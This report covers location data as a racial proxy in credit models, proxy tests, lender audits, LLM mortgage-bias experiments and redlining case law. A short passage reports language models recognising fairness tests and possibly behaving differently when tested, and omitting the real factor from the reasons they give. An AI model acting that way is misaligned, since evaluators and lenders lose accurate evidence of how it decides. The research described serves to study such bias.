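The weight on location is now b + c × d, where b is location's own effect, c is the race-linked effect, and d is how closely location tracks race. If the model has other inputs, d measures how closely location tracks race among applicants who are alike on all those inputs.

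Suppose b is 0.3, so that each extra point in a tract's default rate adds 0.3 points to an applicant's own risk. Suppose also that c is 2 points and d is 0.10. A model without race then gives location a weight of 0.3 + 2 × 0.10 = 0.5. Ellis's and Morgan's tracts have default rates 6 points apart, so the model's estimates differ by 3 points, which is the gap between Ellis's 4 percent and Morgan's 7 percent. Of those 3 points, 1.8 come from location itself and 1.2 from its link to race.

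Those 1.2 points can determine whether the lender approves an application. If Ellis's tract has the average default rate among the lender's applicants, a model with a weight of 0.3 would still estimate 4 percent for Ellis and 5.8 percent for Morgan. Both estimates are below the lender's 6 percent limit, so the lender would approve both applicants.

Whether the tract default rate counts as a proxy depends on the definition. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, discusses a definition from Federal Reserve research under which a feature is a proxy only if it is related to the outcome entirely through group membership, which would require b to be zero in the equations. The lender's feature is not a proxy under this definition because b is 0.3, even though 40 percent of its weight comes from race. Sharma objects that the definition makes the label depend on one prediction task and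 ignores how strongly the feature reveals group membership. Morgan could add that a feature with even a little predictive value of its own would not count as a proxy.

To estimate b, a lender has to include race when it builds the model. It can then average over race when it scores applicants, which is one of the methods tested in *De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions* (2024). This is harder for a car lender, which would have to estimate race with a method like BISG. Those estimates already use the tract, so the lender can't use them to cleanly separate the effect of race from that of location. Even a good estimate of b may reflect past discrimination, if costly loans raised the default rate in Morgan's tract.

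### Sharma's test for racial pockets

Lenders also need a way to decide which features deserve this scrutiny. In the lecture slides *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, Barocas (2019) notes that accurate decisions often require inputs that correlate with protected traits, and that it is not obvious how strong the correlation must be to cause concern. Sharma, who works for Upstart, proposes a numerical test. Upstart runs an AI-based lending marketplace, funded the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods.

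The test divides a feature's values into regions. For a ZIP code or census tract, each place can be a region. For a number such as the tract's default rate, a region might hold one-tenth of the applicants, ranked from the lowest rate to the highest. The lender calculates what share of the applicants in each region belong to a protected group, and flags the feature if the share in any region reaches

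T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ).

Here π is the group's share of all applicants, and B is the strength of evidence the lender demands, measured as the factor by which a region must multiply the odds of group membership. In the BISG example, Morgan's tract multiplied those odds by ten.

If 12 percent of applicants are Black and B is 19, T is 2.28 / (0.88 + 2.28), or about 72 percent. A tract in which 80 percent of applicants are Black multiplies the odds that an applicant is Black by 29, so the test flags the tract label as a proxy. The test might not flag the tract's default rate. If 55 percent of applicants in the highest tenth of default rates were Black, being in that tenth would multiply the odds by only 9.

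The threshold depends on π, the group's share of applicants, so that the test is equally strict for every group. With a fixed threshold of 95 percent, a region would have to multiply the odds of membership by 19 for a group that makes up half the applicants, but by about 614 for a group that makes up 3 percent. Features that reveal membership of small groups would therefore almost never fail the test.

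Lenders often screen features by correlation instead, which can miss a pocket where one group is concentrated. Correlation measures whether the group's share tends to rise or fall as the feature increases. If the share is high only in the middle of the range, the rise on one side cancels the fall on the other. Sharma created 10,000 artificial records, 20 percent of them for group members, and concentrated the members in one-tenth of the range near the middle. Members made up about 91 percent of the records in that pocket, but the correlation was 0.02, close to zero. The test's estimate of the share averaged 86 percent, above the threshold of 83 percent.

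The correlation can also be low when a rare value strongly indicates group membership. When only 1 percent of the records had the revealing value, and about 91 percent of those belonged to the group, the correlation was 0.18. A single heavily Black tract among hundreds could be just as easy to miss in an average, yet a flexible model can learn a separate rule for it.

The test can err in either direction. When Sharma set the pocket's true share exactly at the threshold of 83 percent, the estimate averaged 78 percent, so the test would usually have missed it. Small regions can cause false alarms. If a tract has only two applicants and both are Black, its share is 100 percent, but that is weak evidence of the next applicant's race. Sharma recommends allowing for this uncertainty. Using larger regions also reduces false alarms, but it can dilute a real pocket.

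The choice of B matters even more. At B = 3, the threshold for a group that makes up 12 percent of applicants falls from 72 percent to 29 percent, and the tract default rate in the earlier example would fail. Sharma leaves B to the lender and suggests using features that reviewers already accept, such as credit scores, as reference points. A lender could choose a value that lets the features it wants to keep pass. A regulator or court would have to ask why the lender chose that value, since US law doesn't specify one.

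The test also can't rule out redundant encoding, because it examines one feature at a time. Each of the three inputs in the earlier example multiplied the odds by 4 and would pass at B = 19, but together they multiplied the odds by 64. Sharma acknowledges this limit and recommends checking a model's outcomes as well. The paper also describes how to adjust a flagged feature instead of deleting it.

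Sharma lets lenders without recorded race use estimated probabilities and lower the threshold to allow for errors, but warns that this correction fails for ZIP codes if the estimates come from BISG. The lender would be using location to estimate race and then testing whether location reveals race. A mortgage lender can avoid this problem by using the race that applicants reported. A car lender could try estimates based only on surnames, though these would be less certain for each applicant.

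## What credit models do with location data

A feature can reveal a lot about race and still have little effect on who gets a loan. To measure that effect, researchers need a model's inputs, its decisions and the borrowers' repayment records, which lenders rarely share. For *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025), a large US online lending platform shared records of 79,251 three-year personal loans from 2019, along with every variable its model used to estimate the risk of default. The platform's software approved and priced loans without human involvement.

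### A profit test of an online lender

The researchers compared the platform's profits on loans to different groups, a test that the economist Gary Becker first proposed. A lender that judges risk correctly charges riskier borrowers enough extra interest to cover their extra defaults, so it should earn about the same return on every group. If loans to one group earn a higher return than loans to others, the lender has probably charged that group too much for its risk.

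Default rates alone would be a poor test of whether a lender holds groups to the same limit. Suppose a lender estimates default risk perfectly and approves everyone whose risk is below 10 percent. If most approved applicants in one group have a risk near 2 percent and most in another near 8 percent, the groups will default at different rates even though the lender applied the same limit to both.

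The table gives the platform's results, all in percent. The researchers report a range of returns for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers together.

| Borrowers | Average annual rate charged | Share who defaulted | Platform's annual return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 20.2 | 13.4 | 7.7 |
| Hispanic | 20.3 | 12.4 | 8.3–8.8 |
| White | 19.4 | 10.7 | 8.3–8.8 |
| Asian | 19.1 | 10.6 | 8.3–8.8 |
| Men | 19.7 | 11.8 | 8.3 |
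| Women | 19.6 | 10.5 | 9.1 |

Black borrowers paid 0.8 percentage points more than white borrowers on average, but the platform earned less on their loans. By the profit test, the platform charged Black borrowers too little for their risk and charged women too much for theirs.

The researchers found little support for two other explanations. The platform had not chosen to earn less from Black borrowers and men, since it sought higher returns on riskier loans and its targets for those groups were among the highest. The gap also did not seem to come from those groups being better at turning down expensive offers. The pattern was similar when the researchers estimated the returns if every approved applicant had accepted the loan they first requested.

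The remaining possibility was miscalibration. A model is calibrated for a group if, among members it gives a 10 percent risk of default, about 10 percent default. The platform withheld its own risk score, so the researchers built a substitute from the same variables, leaving out race and sex. Their model underestimated defaults among Black borrowers and slightly overestimated them among women. At any given interest rate on the platform, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men, which suggests that the platform's score made the same errors.

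When the researchers added estimated race and sex to their model, its predictions matched the default rates of every group. Under that model, the approval rate would fall by about 3 percentage points for Black applicants and rise by about 1.5 points for women. Black borrowers' average interest rate would rise by 0.8 points. The model's overall accuracy, measured as the chance that it ranked a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer, rose only from 66.5 to 66.7 percent. A lender that checked only overall accuracy would have missed the original model's errors for particular groups.

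### Three different findings

In the audit, Black borrowers had a higher average interest rate, which is a gap in outcomes. The model also underestimated their defaults, which is an error in predicted risk that helped them in this case. People often confuse these two findings.

The audit does not measure a gap caused by location. To do that, researchers would have to change a location feature while holding the other inputs fixed, or retrain the model without it. Coots and colleagues had the platform's variables but do not list them in the paper, so readers cannot tell whether location was among them.

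A location feature can raise Black applicants' estimated default risk even in a model that underestimates that risk. In the earlier example of omitted-variable bias, Black applicants defaulted 2 percentage points more often than white applicants from tracts with the same default rate. Suppose 70 percent of applicants from tracts like Morgan's are Black. A model without race gives all applicants from these tracts the average estimate of 7 percent, although the true rates are 7.6 percent for Black applicants and 5.6 percent for white applicants.

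The lender could correct this model in two ways. Adding race to the score would make it accurate for each group but raise Morgan's estimate to 7.6 percent. Removing only the part of the tract's weight that comes from its link to race would lower the estimate to 5.8 percent, and the lender would approve the loan. Calling the original model "biased against Morgan" could therefore refer to either the weight on location or the accuracy of the prediction.

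Location may also have affected the audit through its estimates of race, which the platform made using BISG, a method that combines surnames with addresses. If the platform's credit model ignored location, adding these estimates would have introduced some information about neighborhoods, and part of the apparent effect of race could be an effect of place. The researchers got similar results when they assigned each borrower a single most likely race, but those labels came from the same estimates.

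The profit test also covers only people who received loans, so a lender could turn away qualified minority applicants at random, price the remaining loans fairly, and still pass. The study examined only one platform, although Coots and colleagues cite other research in which consumer credit scores also underestimated risk for Black borrowers.

### Gaps in mortgage lending

Federal mortgage data include applicants' race, so researchers can measure gaps in outcomes without using BISG to estimate race. *Decomposing Discrimination* (2026) covers conventional home-purchase loans in New York State in 2022. Lenders denied 17.0 percent of Black applicants and 9.5 percent of white applicants. On average, minority residents made up 57.7 percent of the population in Black applicants' census tracts and 27.2 percent in white applicants' tracts. But Black applicants also had lower incomes and wanted to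 borrow a larger share of the home's value, so the gap in denials does not show how much location contributed.

Racial gaps in mortgage interest rates usually shrink when researchers compare borrowers with similar finances. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (Cook and Kazinnik, 2025) collects several estimates, measured in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). Popick (2022) found that Black borrowers paid 13.1 basis points more than white borrowers before adjustment and 6.5 more after adjustment for factors such as debt and loan size. Hurtado and Sakong (2024) adjusted for more factors, including the results of lenders' underwriting systems, and found a gap of only about 0.5 basis points, though they studied a broader set of loans.

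Such adjustments can hide the effect of a location feature. Suppose a researcher studied Ellis and Morgan's lender and adjusted for every input to its model, including the tract default rate. The remaining effect of race would be zero, even if the tract default rate accounted for most refusals of Black applicants, because the model gives the same result for any two people with the same inputs. A small adjusted gap can show that a lender did not use race directly, though the inputs may still be harmful.

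*The Role of Race in Mortgage Application Denials*, a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that disparities in denials did not vary with the racial makeup of the property's neighborhood after accounting for the applicant's own race. Racial gaps were smaller in higher-income neighborhoods. This is evidence against a simple form of redlining in which lenders deny applicants more often just because the property is in a Black neighborhood. But the study covers only people who applied, and denial records do not show which location features the lenders' models used.

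Bartlett, Morse, Stanton and Wallace (2022) asked whether algorithmic lenders treated minority borrowers better than traditional lenders did. They used the mortgage-pricing rules of government-backed mortgage companies and the Federal Housing Administration to help separate the charge for credit risk from anything else a lender adds to the interest rate. According to a review by Aldridge and Krawciw (2026) in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, algorithmic lenders still charged Black and Latino borrowers more, but the gaps were smaller than at traditional lenders.

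Robert Bartlett worked on both the mortgage study and the later fintech audit, whose results seem to show the opposite for Black borrowers. Both results can be true because the mortgage study compared interest rates among borrowers with similar measured risk, while the audit compared what a personal-loan platform earned after defaults. The audit shows that a higher average rate is weak evidence of overcharging unless researchers can also see who repaid, but it does not overturn the mortgage finding. Neither study isolates the effect of a location feature.

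### Flexible models and missing inputs

Machine learning can widen racial gaps in credit without inferring anyone's race. Fuster and co-authors (2022) used US mortgage data to study what happens when a lender replaces a traditional default model with a machine-learning one. According to Aldridge and Krawciw's summary, the new model increased differences in credit outcomes both between and within racial and ethnic groups. Most of the increase came from the model's ability to find relationships that a simpler model would miss, rather than from an input that served as a proxy for race.

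Suppose a simple model adds 1 point of risk for a small down payment and 1 point for a low income, so an applicant with both gets 2 points. A flexible model might estimate that the combination is riskier than the two factors added together and assign it 4 points. If the combination is more common among Black applicants, their average estimated risk will rise, even if the model cannot infer anyone's race. The 2 points added by the flexible model may also be accurate.

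This limits how much a lender can reduce racial gaps by deleting location features. If a gap comes from how a model combines income and down payment, it will remain after the ZIP code is removed. If it comes from a tract feature that stands in for race, deleting that feature may help, unless other inputs carry the same information. The Fuster result suggests that the first cause matters more in mortgage default models, but it does not measure the effect of adding detailed tract features.

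The legal scholar Talia Gillis has long questioned the focus on algorithms' inputs. Coots and colleagues cite her article *The Input Fallacy* (2022) as part of a movement to judge algorithms by their outcomes. Their own audit supports this approach, since the substitute model made different errors for different groups even though it used neither race nor sex.

More recent simulations show that the choice of model also affects the gap in approvals between white and non-white applicants. In *Algorithmic UDAP*, Gillis, Stacy and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models on each of three datasets, varying the inputs, the type of model and its settings. One dataset contained mortgage applications from Suffolk County, Massachusetts, which includes Boston. Some models with similar accuracy had quite different gaps, so a lender can't assume that matching its current model's accuracy requires the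 same gap.

The simulations do not show what would happen if a lender removed only location, because the researchers varied several things at once. The mortgage models predicted whether lenders had approved an application, not whether the borrower repaid, so a model could achieve high accuracy by reproducing past discrimination.

### Training with and without neighborhood data

The clearest way to test the effect of a census-tract feature would be to train the same credit model twice on the same loans, once with the feature and once without it, and compare approvals and prediction errors by race. Few studies isolate the effect of geography, and the closest recent example of this design is about property taxes rather than credit.

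*Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026) tested models that estimate home values for property taxes. The researchers added census data about each home's block group, a subdivision of a census tract, but no data on race or ethnicity. This made the estimates more accurate in all kinds of neighborhoods, with slightly larger percentage gains in mostly Black ones. On average, assessed values fell where more than about 30 percent of residents were Black and tended to rise elsewhere. They also tended to fall in lower-income neighborhoods and rise in higher-income ones.

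A lower assessment usually means a smaller tax bill for a homeowner, so in this case location data helped many Black neighborhoods and also improved accuracy. But if a mortgage lender's model lowered its estimate of a home's value, the change could hurt a borrower, because the loan would be larger relative to that value and the lender might charge more or refuse. The study supports the argument that leaving out neighborhood data can produce errors that harm Black residents, but it can't show who would gain if lenders added the same data to a credit model.

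Added data could widen access to credit in a similar way. If people in a neighborhood repay more reliably than their credit scores suggest, a model with local repayment data could approve some applicants whom a simpler model would refuse. For example, if the default rate in Morgan's tract fell from 9 percent to 2 percent after a large employer reopened, the tract feature would then count in Morgan's favor.

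There is little evidence that non-traditional data widens access to credit. Coots and colleagues audited a platform that used it alongside traditional credit data, and found that Black borrowers paid less than their default rates would justify. They also estimated that the race-blind model would approve more Black applicants than the race-aware one. But they did not compare the platform's model with one that used only traditional data, so they can't show that the additional data caused these advantages. The benefit also came from an error, which a lender would have a financial reason to correct.

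### The same loan file with a different city

Large language models (LLMs) make some experiments easier because researchers can give one a loan file, change one line, and ask again. Lenders do not normally let an LLM decide on loans by itself, and specialized models usually predict default better from tables of numbers. However, lenders may use LLMs to extract information from documents for a conventional credit model.

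*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the few tests that isolate the effect of location. The researchers made six copies of each of 1,000 real mortgage applications from 2022, combining three credit scores with two cities in the same state and keeping all other details the same. The two cities were those with the highest and lowest shares of Black residents among places with more than 50,000 people. The researchers then asked the January 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate.

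In separate experiments, the applicant's race was stated, or the applicant was given a name that most people associate with Black or white Americans. The table shows how the model's recommendations changed.

| Change to the file | Difference in approval rate | Difference in interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| White applicant to Black applicant | −8.5 points | +35 basis points |
| Typically white name to typically Black name | −1.3 points | +10 basis points |
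| Least-Black city to most-Black city | −0.3 points (not statistically significant) | +6 basis points |

Six basis points would cost a borrower about $200 in the first year of a $334,000 mortgage, the average loan in the data. The difference was larger for applicants with low credit scores. Bowen, Price and colleagues (2026) presented figures for the same study in which the difference was about 2 basis points larger for applicants whose scores were one standard deviation, or 61 points, below average.

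Location caused this gap, because nothing else in the file changed. But this does not show that the model used the city to infer race. Cities with many Black residents may differ from others in ways that affect mortgage risk, and the model may have learned those differences from its training text.

The comparison was also weak in much of the country because the two cities in a state often had similar shares of Black residents. Georgia's cities were 92.3 percent and 10.3 percent Black, but in twelve states the difference was less than 5 percentage points. In Montana, Great Falls was 1.2 percent Black and Bozeman was 0.6 percent. An average over all the states could hide a larger effect in states where the cities differ more. A test with census tracts might also give a different result, since a tract is usually a better indicator of race than a city.

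Bowen and colleagues also gave the model 1,000 real loans without the borrowers' race. It recommended interest rates about 30 basis points higher for Black borrowers. After adjustment for credit scores, debts and loan-to-value ratios, the gap fell to about 6 basis points and was no longer statistically significant. When the researchers disclosed race, the adjusted gap was 43 basis points. Black and white borrowers had similar delinquency rates, so the extra charge did not seem to reflect worse repayment, but the sample was too small to rule out a difference in delinquency rates of several percentage points in either direction.

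When the file stated the applicant's race, an instruction to "use no bias" eliminated the approval gap and reduced the interest-rate gap by about 60 percent. The researchers did not report the same test for cities. The instruction might work less well there, because a city is an ordinary part of a mortgage application and is harder for a model to recognize as something to ignore than a line about race.

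Cook and Kazinnik tested five open models in July 2024: Mistral v0.3, two sizes of Llama 3.1, Command R and Command R+. They used 197 simulated mortgage files and signaled race through the applicant's university. On average, the models charged graduates of Howard University, a historically Black institution, between 1 and 16 basis points more than they charged graduates of Brigham Young University, which is mostly white. Almost all Brigham Young students are members of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, so the difference may partly reflect religion.

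The racial gap also depended on how much other information the file contained. Command R charged Black applicants 97 basis points less than white applicants when given only a credit score and the applicant's race, but 23 basis points more with a fuller file. A result from a short, artificial prompt may therefore reveal little about how the same model would treat a complete application.

### Newer language models

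Tests of newer models have found less bias, but they vary names rather than race-linked addresses. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, tested Google's Gemma 3 12B on 1,500 pairs of mortgage files that differed only in whether the applicant's name was typically Black or white, and found no gap in approvals.

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five models: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, and two with openly available weights, Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3. Its credit files came from *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026), which has test cases for hiring, lending and medical decisions. The models rated applications, approved or rejected them, and ranked them against each other. None of the 36 planned comparisons between racial groups, across hiring, lending and medicine,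 showed a statistically significant difference after correction for the number of tests. The lending test could still have missed a small penalty in the rankings.

Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. Vohra and Ravikiran showed the models groups of four applications that were identical except for names associated with different races. When later asked what the request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89 percent of the time. In other groups, the applications differed only in an irrelevant detail, such as a hobby or a neighborhood, and the models ranked them equally every time. Vohra and Ravikiran had matched the neighborhoods so that they would be irrelevant to the decision, so this result does not show how the models would respond to addresses in mostly Black and mostly white areas.

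A lender can't determine whether a model relied on an applicant's address by reading the model's explanation. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 2,500 artificial loan applications and found that Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When changing the applicant's religion reversed the decision, religion appeared among the reasons in only 12.4 percent of the model's responses. An address could also be left out of the model's reasons.

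Language models can also make mistakes about location before a credit model processes the file. *MortarBench* (2026) tested AI agents that process mortgage applications, which includes reading bank statements. The researchers added deposits from people with names in different languages and asked the agents whether the money came from abroad. The agents labeled 15.7 percent of deposits from people with English names as foreign. The rate for non-English names was 58.3 percentage points higher on average, even though a name doesn't show where a payment came from.

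Writing Arabic, Hindi and Chinese names in the Latin alphabet reduced their rate to 52.9 percent, still more than three times the rate for English names. The researchers did not test whether these labels changed any loan decisions. But if a lender used them to decide which deposits needed more documents, applicants with non-English names would face extra checks, even if the credit model used neither names nor addresses.

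## How redlining is proved as intentional discrimination

A lender accused of redlining has rarely written down that it avoids Black neighborhoods, so whoever sues must usually infer intent from the lender's conduct, such as where it opened offices and how its staff talked about the places it didn't serve. Courts and regulators developed this method of proof for decisions made by people. A credit model can produce the same lending pattern without anyone having chosen it, in which case the usual evidence of intent may not exist.

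The interagency procedures published by the FDIC describe two kinds of evidence of disparate treatment. Overt evidence is an openly discriminatory statement or rule, such as a credit card with a $750 limit for people aged 21 to 30 and a $1,500 limit for anyone older. It is illegal for a loan officer to tell a customer that the bank dislikes lending to Native Americans but has to obey the law, even if the bank approves the loan. Comparative evidence is a difference in treatment that the lender cannot credibly explain. Most redlining cases rely on comparative evidence, but they compare neighborhoods instead of individual applicants.

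Intent is hard to prove, but a lender found to have discriminated intentionally loses its best defense, that the factor it used predicts losses. In 1978 the Supreme Court held that a Los Angeles pension plan unlawfully discriminated by sex in employment because it made women contribute more than men, even though the plan was correct that women live longer on average. By the same reasoning, a lender that uses a tract's default rate as a substitute for race cannot defend itself by showing that the rate is predictive.

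### Inferring intent from circumstances

The standard list of clues to discriminatory intent comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977). A nonprofit developer wanted to build racially integrated low- and moderate-income housing in a Chicago suburb where 27 of about 64,000 residents were Black. The village had zoned the land for single-family houses and refused to rezone it. The refusal hurt Black families more than white ones, but the Court held that this alone did not violate the Constitution's equal protection guarantee. The developer had to show that race was a motivating factor, though not necessarily the only or main one.

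A court begins with the effect of the decision. Occasionally the effect is so lopsided that only race can explain it. The Court's examples included Tuskegee, Alabama, where the legislature had turned a square city boundary into a 28-sided figure that left out nearly all of the city's 400 Black voters and not one white voter. Few cases are that clear, so judges also look at:

- the history behind the decision, especially earlier discrimination by the same body;
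- the sequence of events that led up to it;
- departures from the usual procedure, or from the standards the decision-maker normally applies;
- minutes, reports and statements from the time.

The sequence of events can matter a great deal in proving intent. The Court wrote that the case would have been far different if the village had zoned the land for apartments and switched to single-family houses on learning of the project. But the single-family zoning dated from 1959, and the village had followed its normal procedure, so it won. The Court sent the developer's Fair Housing Act claims back to the appeals court, as Illinois Issues' *Judicial Rulings* (1977) reported. The appeals court later held that a discriminatory effect could sometimes violate the Act without proof of intent.

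Arlington Heights was a constitutional case against a government, but courts have since used the same kinds of evidence in Fair Housing Act cases. A bank might depart from its normal standards, for example, if its rule is to open a branch wherever deposits pass a certain level and it follows that rule everywhere except in the one Black district that qualifies.

In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court explained what it meant by discriminatory intent. Massachusetts gave veterans preference for civil service jobs. More than 98 percent of the state's veterans were men, so legislators almost certainly knew the rule would disadvantage women. The Court still upheld it, holding that discriminatory purpose means choosing or reaffirming a course of action at least partly "because of," not merely "in spite of," the harm to a group. Knowing about the harm is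 evidence of purpose, but it isn't enough by itself.

### The neighbors' race in *Laufman*

The year before *Arlington Heights*, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Ohio had to decide in *Laufman v. Oakley Bldg. & Loan Co.* (1976) whether the Fair Housing Act covered redlining. The plaintiffs claimed that Oakley, a savings lender, had refused them a mortgage because of the racial makeup of the neighborhood where they were buying. They did not claim that Oakley objected to their own race. Oakley asked the judge, David Porter, to end the case without a trial, arguing that Congress had listed the lending practices it wanted to ban and had not included redlining.

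Porter refused. At the time, the Act prohibited denying a loan because of the race of the borrower, or of the owners or occupants of the dwelling or dwellings "in relation to which" the loan was made. He reasoned that Congress could have written "for which" if it had meant only the house being bought. He admitted that the wording was not entirely clear, but read it as "an explicit prohibition of 'redlining'". He reached the same result under another section of the Act, which forbids making a home unavailable because of race. Few people can buy a home without a mortgage, so refusing one makes the home unavailable.

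The opinion also explains how redlining could help create the decline that lenders said they feared. People routinely move out of every neighborhood. If mortgages cost more in an area where Black families are arriving, white buyers, who can easily buy elsewhere, stop filling the vacancies. The area then becomes mostly Black even if no white resident flees.

Oakley had complained that regulators told it both to lend in such areas and to be careful about lending in declining ones. A lawyer for the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, which supervised savings lenders, answered that there was no conflict. A lender could consider the borrower's credit and how easily the house would sell, including the effect of its location, but could not assume from a neighborhood's racial mix that it was declining. Porter agreed that this was the law.

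Ellis and Morgan's lender would say its tract default rate falls on the permitted side of that line, since the rate measures losses and doesn't count residents by race. But the Board, in its own stricter guideline, warned that refusing loans solely because of the age of an area's houses or the income of its residents might be discriminatory in effect.

Congress rewrote the lending section in 1988 and removed the words about occupants that Porter had relied on. The current text, which the CFPB quotes in its 2026 rule, forbids discrimination against "any person" in home lending because of race, without specifying whose race. The examination procedures still treat the characteristics of a neighborhood's residents as covered, and the section on making homes unavailable is still in force. Even so, a lender disputing the regulators' definition of redlining would have a better textual argument today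 than Oakley had.

The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Laufman v. Oakley Building & Loan Company* identifies the case as the first federal decision to hold that race-based lending discrimination violates the Fair Housing Act, and reports that the parties settled before a verdict. The first plaintiffs to win a judgment on such a claim did so in another Ohio court in 1977, in *Harrison v. Otto G. Heinzeroth Mortgage Company*, and received $7,500 (Nash, 2008). In a class action filed in 1979 against two Texas savings lenders, the court let the plaintiffs sue as a group, but the lenders won, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Fisher v. Dallas Federal Savings and Loan Association*. Most of the large redlining cases since then were brought by the government, which can examine a bank's internal records before it sues.

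### Comparing a lender with its peers

A government redlining case usually begins with examiners mapping the area where the bank lent and anywhere else it could reasonably have been expected to lend. Banks draw their own territories for the Community Reinvestment Act, but RATA Associates' *Redlining Analysis* (2026), a consultancy's guide to the federal procedures, warns that these may be too narrow. Examiners also check for minority neighborhoods just outside the bank's boundary. Otherwise a bank could leave the Black part of a city out of its territory and be judged only on how it treated the suburbs.

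Examiners then identify the majority-minority census tracts, where at least half of the residents belong to minority groups, and calculate what percentage of the lender's applications and loans come from those tracts. They compare these percentages with those of other lenders in the same market, according to BankersOnline (2023), a trade site for bank compliance staff. The Justice Department has commonly chosen peers that received between half and twice as many applications as the lender under review.

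Examiners look at applications as well as approvals because a lender's denial rates can look fair even if it keeps people from applying. They also compare the lender with its peers to account for differences in demand. If few people in majority-minority tracts want mortgages, every lender should get a low share of its applications from those tracts.

Suppose a lender receives 2,000 applications in a year, 120 of them (6 percent) from majority-minority tracts, while its peers get 15 percent of theirs from the same tracts. At the peers' rate, the lender would have received 300 from those tracts. If each application had an independent 15 percent chance of coming from one of them, the number would have a standard deviation of about 16. The shortfall of 180 is more than eleven standard deviations. The Supreme Court has treated a gap of more than two or three standard deviations as grounds to doubt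 that chance explains it.

The calculation rules out chance but not other explanations. For example, the lender might specialize in large loans or get most of its customers from a builder in the outer suburbs. A large number of applications can also make a small gap look significant. A lender with 20,000 applications and a 14 percent share would be four standard deviations below the same 15 percent benchmark, but few people would call that redlining. The method can also miss redlining when all the lenders in a city avoid its Black neighborhoods, because it only compares them with each other.

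Trade groups asked the CFPB to state in its 2026 rule that a lender's lagging behind its peers cannot by itself support a claim of disparate treatment. The agency declined and left the question to the courts.

In practice the government rarely relies on the gap alone. Examiners ask the lender to explain it, then test the explanation against the rest of the lender's conduct. If the lender says it chose its office locations based on house prices, they look for Black neighborhoods with similar prices and no office. They check which areas received the lender's mailings, who was pictured in them, and where its loan officers looked for business. They also read the lender's emails, because one that insults a neighborhood's residents can turn an unexplained gap into evidence of motive.

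This method was designed to find lenders that avoid certain neighborhoods, which Ellis and Morgan's lender doesn't do. It may advertise in Morgan's tract and receive as many applications there as its peers, then refuse most of them because of the default rate. Its share of applications would look normal, and only its share of loans would be low. An examiner who noticed would have to find out how the model worked and why its developers had built it that way. If the product were a car loan, the examiner would have no public data like the mortgage reports for comparing lenders.

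### From Decatur Federal to Trident

In its first big case, the Justice Department alleged both that a lender rejected Black applicants because of their race and that it avoided Black neighborhoods. In 1988 the *Atlanta Journal-Constitution* published "The Color of Money", a series showing that Atlanta's banks and savings lenders made far fewer home loans in Black neighborhoods than in white ones with similar incomes. The department then examined thousands of applications at Decatur Federal, one of the city's largest mortgage lenders. Using statistical analysis, it found that race affected who got a loan even after accounting for applicants' finances. It also accused the company of drawing its official territory to leave out Black neighborhoods and of doing little to attract business there. Decatur Federal settled in 1992 and agreed to pay $1 million to 48 rejected Black applicants.

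In the 1994 Chevy Chase case, the Justice Department accused a bank operating in and around Washington, D.C., of opening its branches and seeking mortgage business almost entirely in white areas. It did not claim that the bank had turned down any qualified Black applicant. The bank denied discriminating but settled. Critics objected that the government was using an antidiscrimination law to tell a business where to open branches. One trade group raised the same objection in its comments on the CFPB's 2026 rule, accusing the agency of imposing community-investment duties on mortgage companies that the Community Reinvestment Act doesn't cover.

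In October 2021 Attorney General Merrick Garland announced an initiative against redlining, which the Justice Department would run with the CFPB and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the supervisor of national banks. The initiative would include nonbank mortgage companies, which take no deposits and make a large share of US home loans.

Trident Mortgage, owned by Berkshire Hathaway, was the first nonbank mortgage lender to settle a federal redlining case. The Justice Department and the CFPB filed the complaint in July 2022. It covered Trident's lending in greater Philadelphia from 2015 to 2019 and closely followed the steps of the examination procedures. The agencies alleged that Trident drew fewer applications from majority-minority neighborhoods than its peers did, that its offices were concentrated in mostly white neighborhoods, that its loan officers did little to find customers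 elsewhere, and that it aimed its marketing at white neighborhoods. They also quoted work emails in which employees used racial slurs and called neighborhoods "ghetto".

Each of these facts except the emails could have an innocent explanation. How much the emails prove depends on who wrote them. A slur from someone who chooses office locations is much better evidence of why the company avoided an area than a clerk's. Trident settled for more than $20 million without a trial, so no court decided how much the emails proved. Decatur Federal and Chevy Chase had also settled before trial. Support for the peer-comparison method therefore comes more from settlements between the government and lenders than from court rulings that test it.

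### Townstone and discouragement

ECOA protects an "applicant", defined as a person who applies for credit, which is a problem in redlining cases because a lender that avoids a neighborhood may never receive an application from it. Since the 1970s, Regulation B has addressed this by forbidding lenders to discourage people, on a prohibited basis, from applying. Commenters on the 2026 rule pointed to dozens of court-approved redlining settlements that relied partly on this provision.

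Townstone Financial, a small Chicago mortgage company, challenged the provision's validity after the CFPB sued it in 2020. The suit concerned the small number of applications Townstone received from Black neighborhoods and remarks made by the hosts of a radio show it used for advertising, including one that described the city's South Side at weekends as "hoodlum weekend". Townstone argued that the law protected only applicants, and a district judge agreed. In July 2024 the Seventh Circuit reversed, holding that ECOA lets the agency adopt rules to prevent evasion and that a lender evades the law when it discourages people from applying. Townstone settled that November for $105,000.

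After the change of administration, the CFPB reversed its position and, in March 2025, joined Townstone in asking the district court to cancel the settlement and return the money. They argued that the agency had targeted the company for protected speech. The judge refused in June, finding that the new leaders' disagreement with the old ones was not an exceptional reason to undo a final judgment. The appeals court's decision also remains in place, so the CFPB keeps its authority to prohibit discouragement, which it then used to narrow the prohibition.

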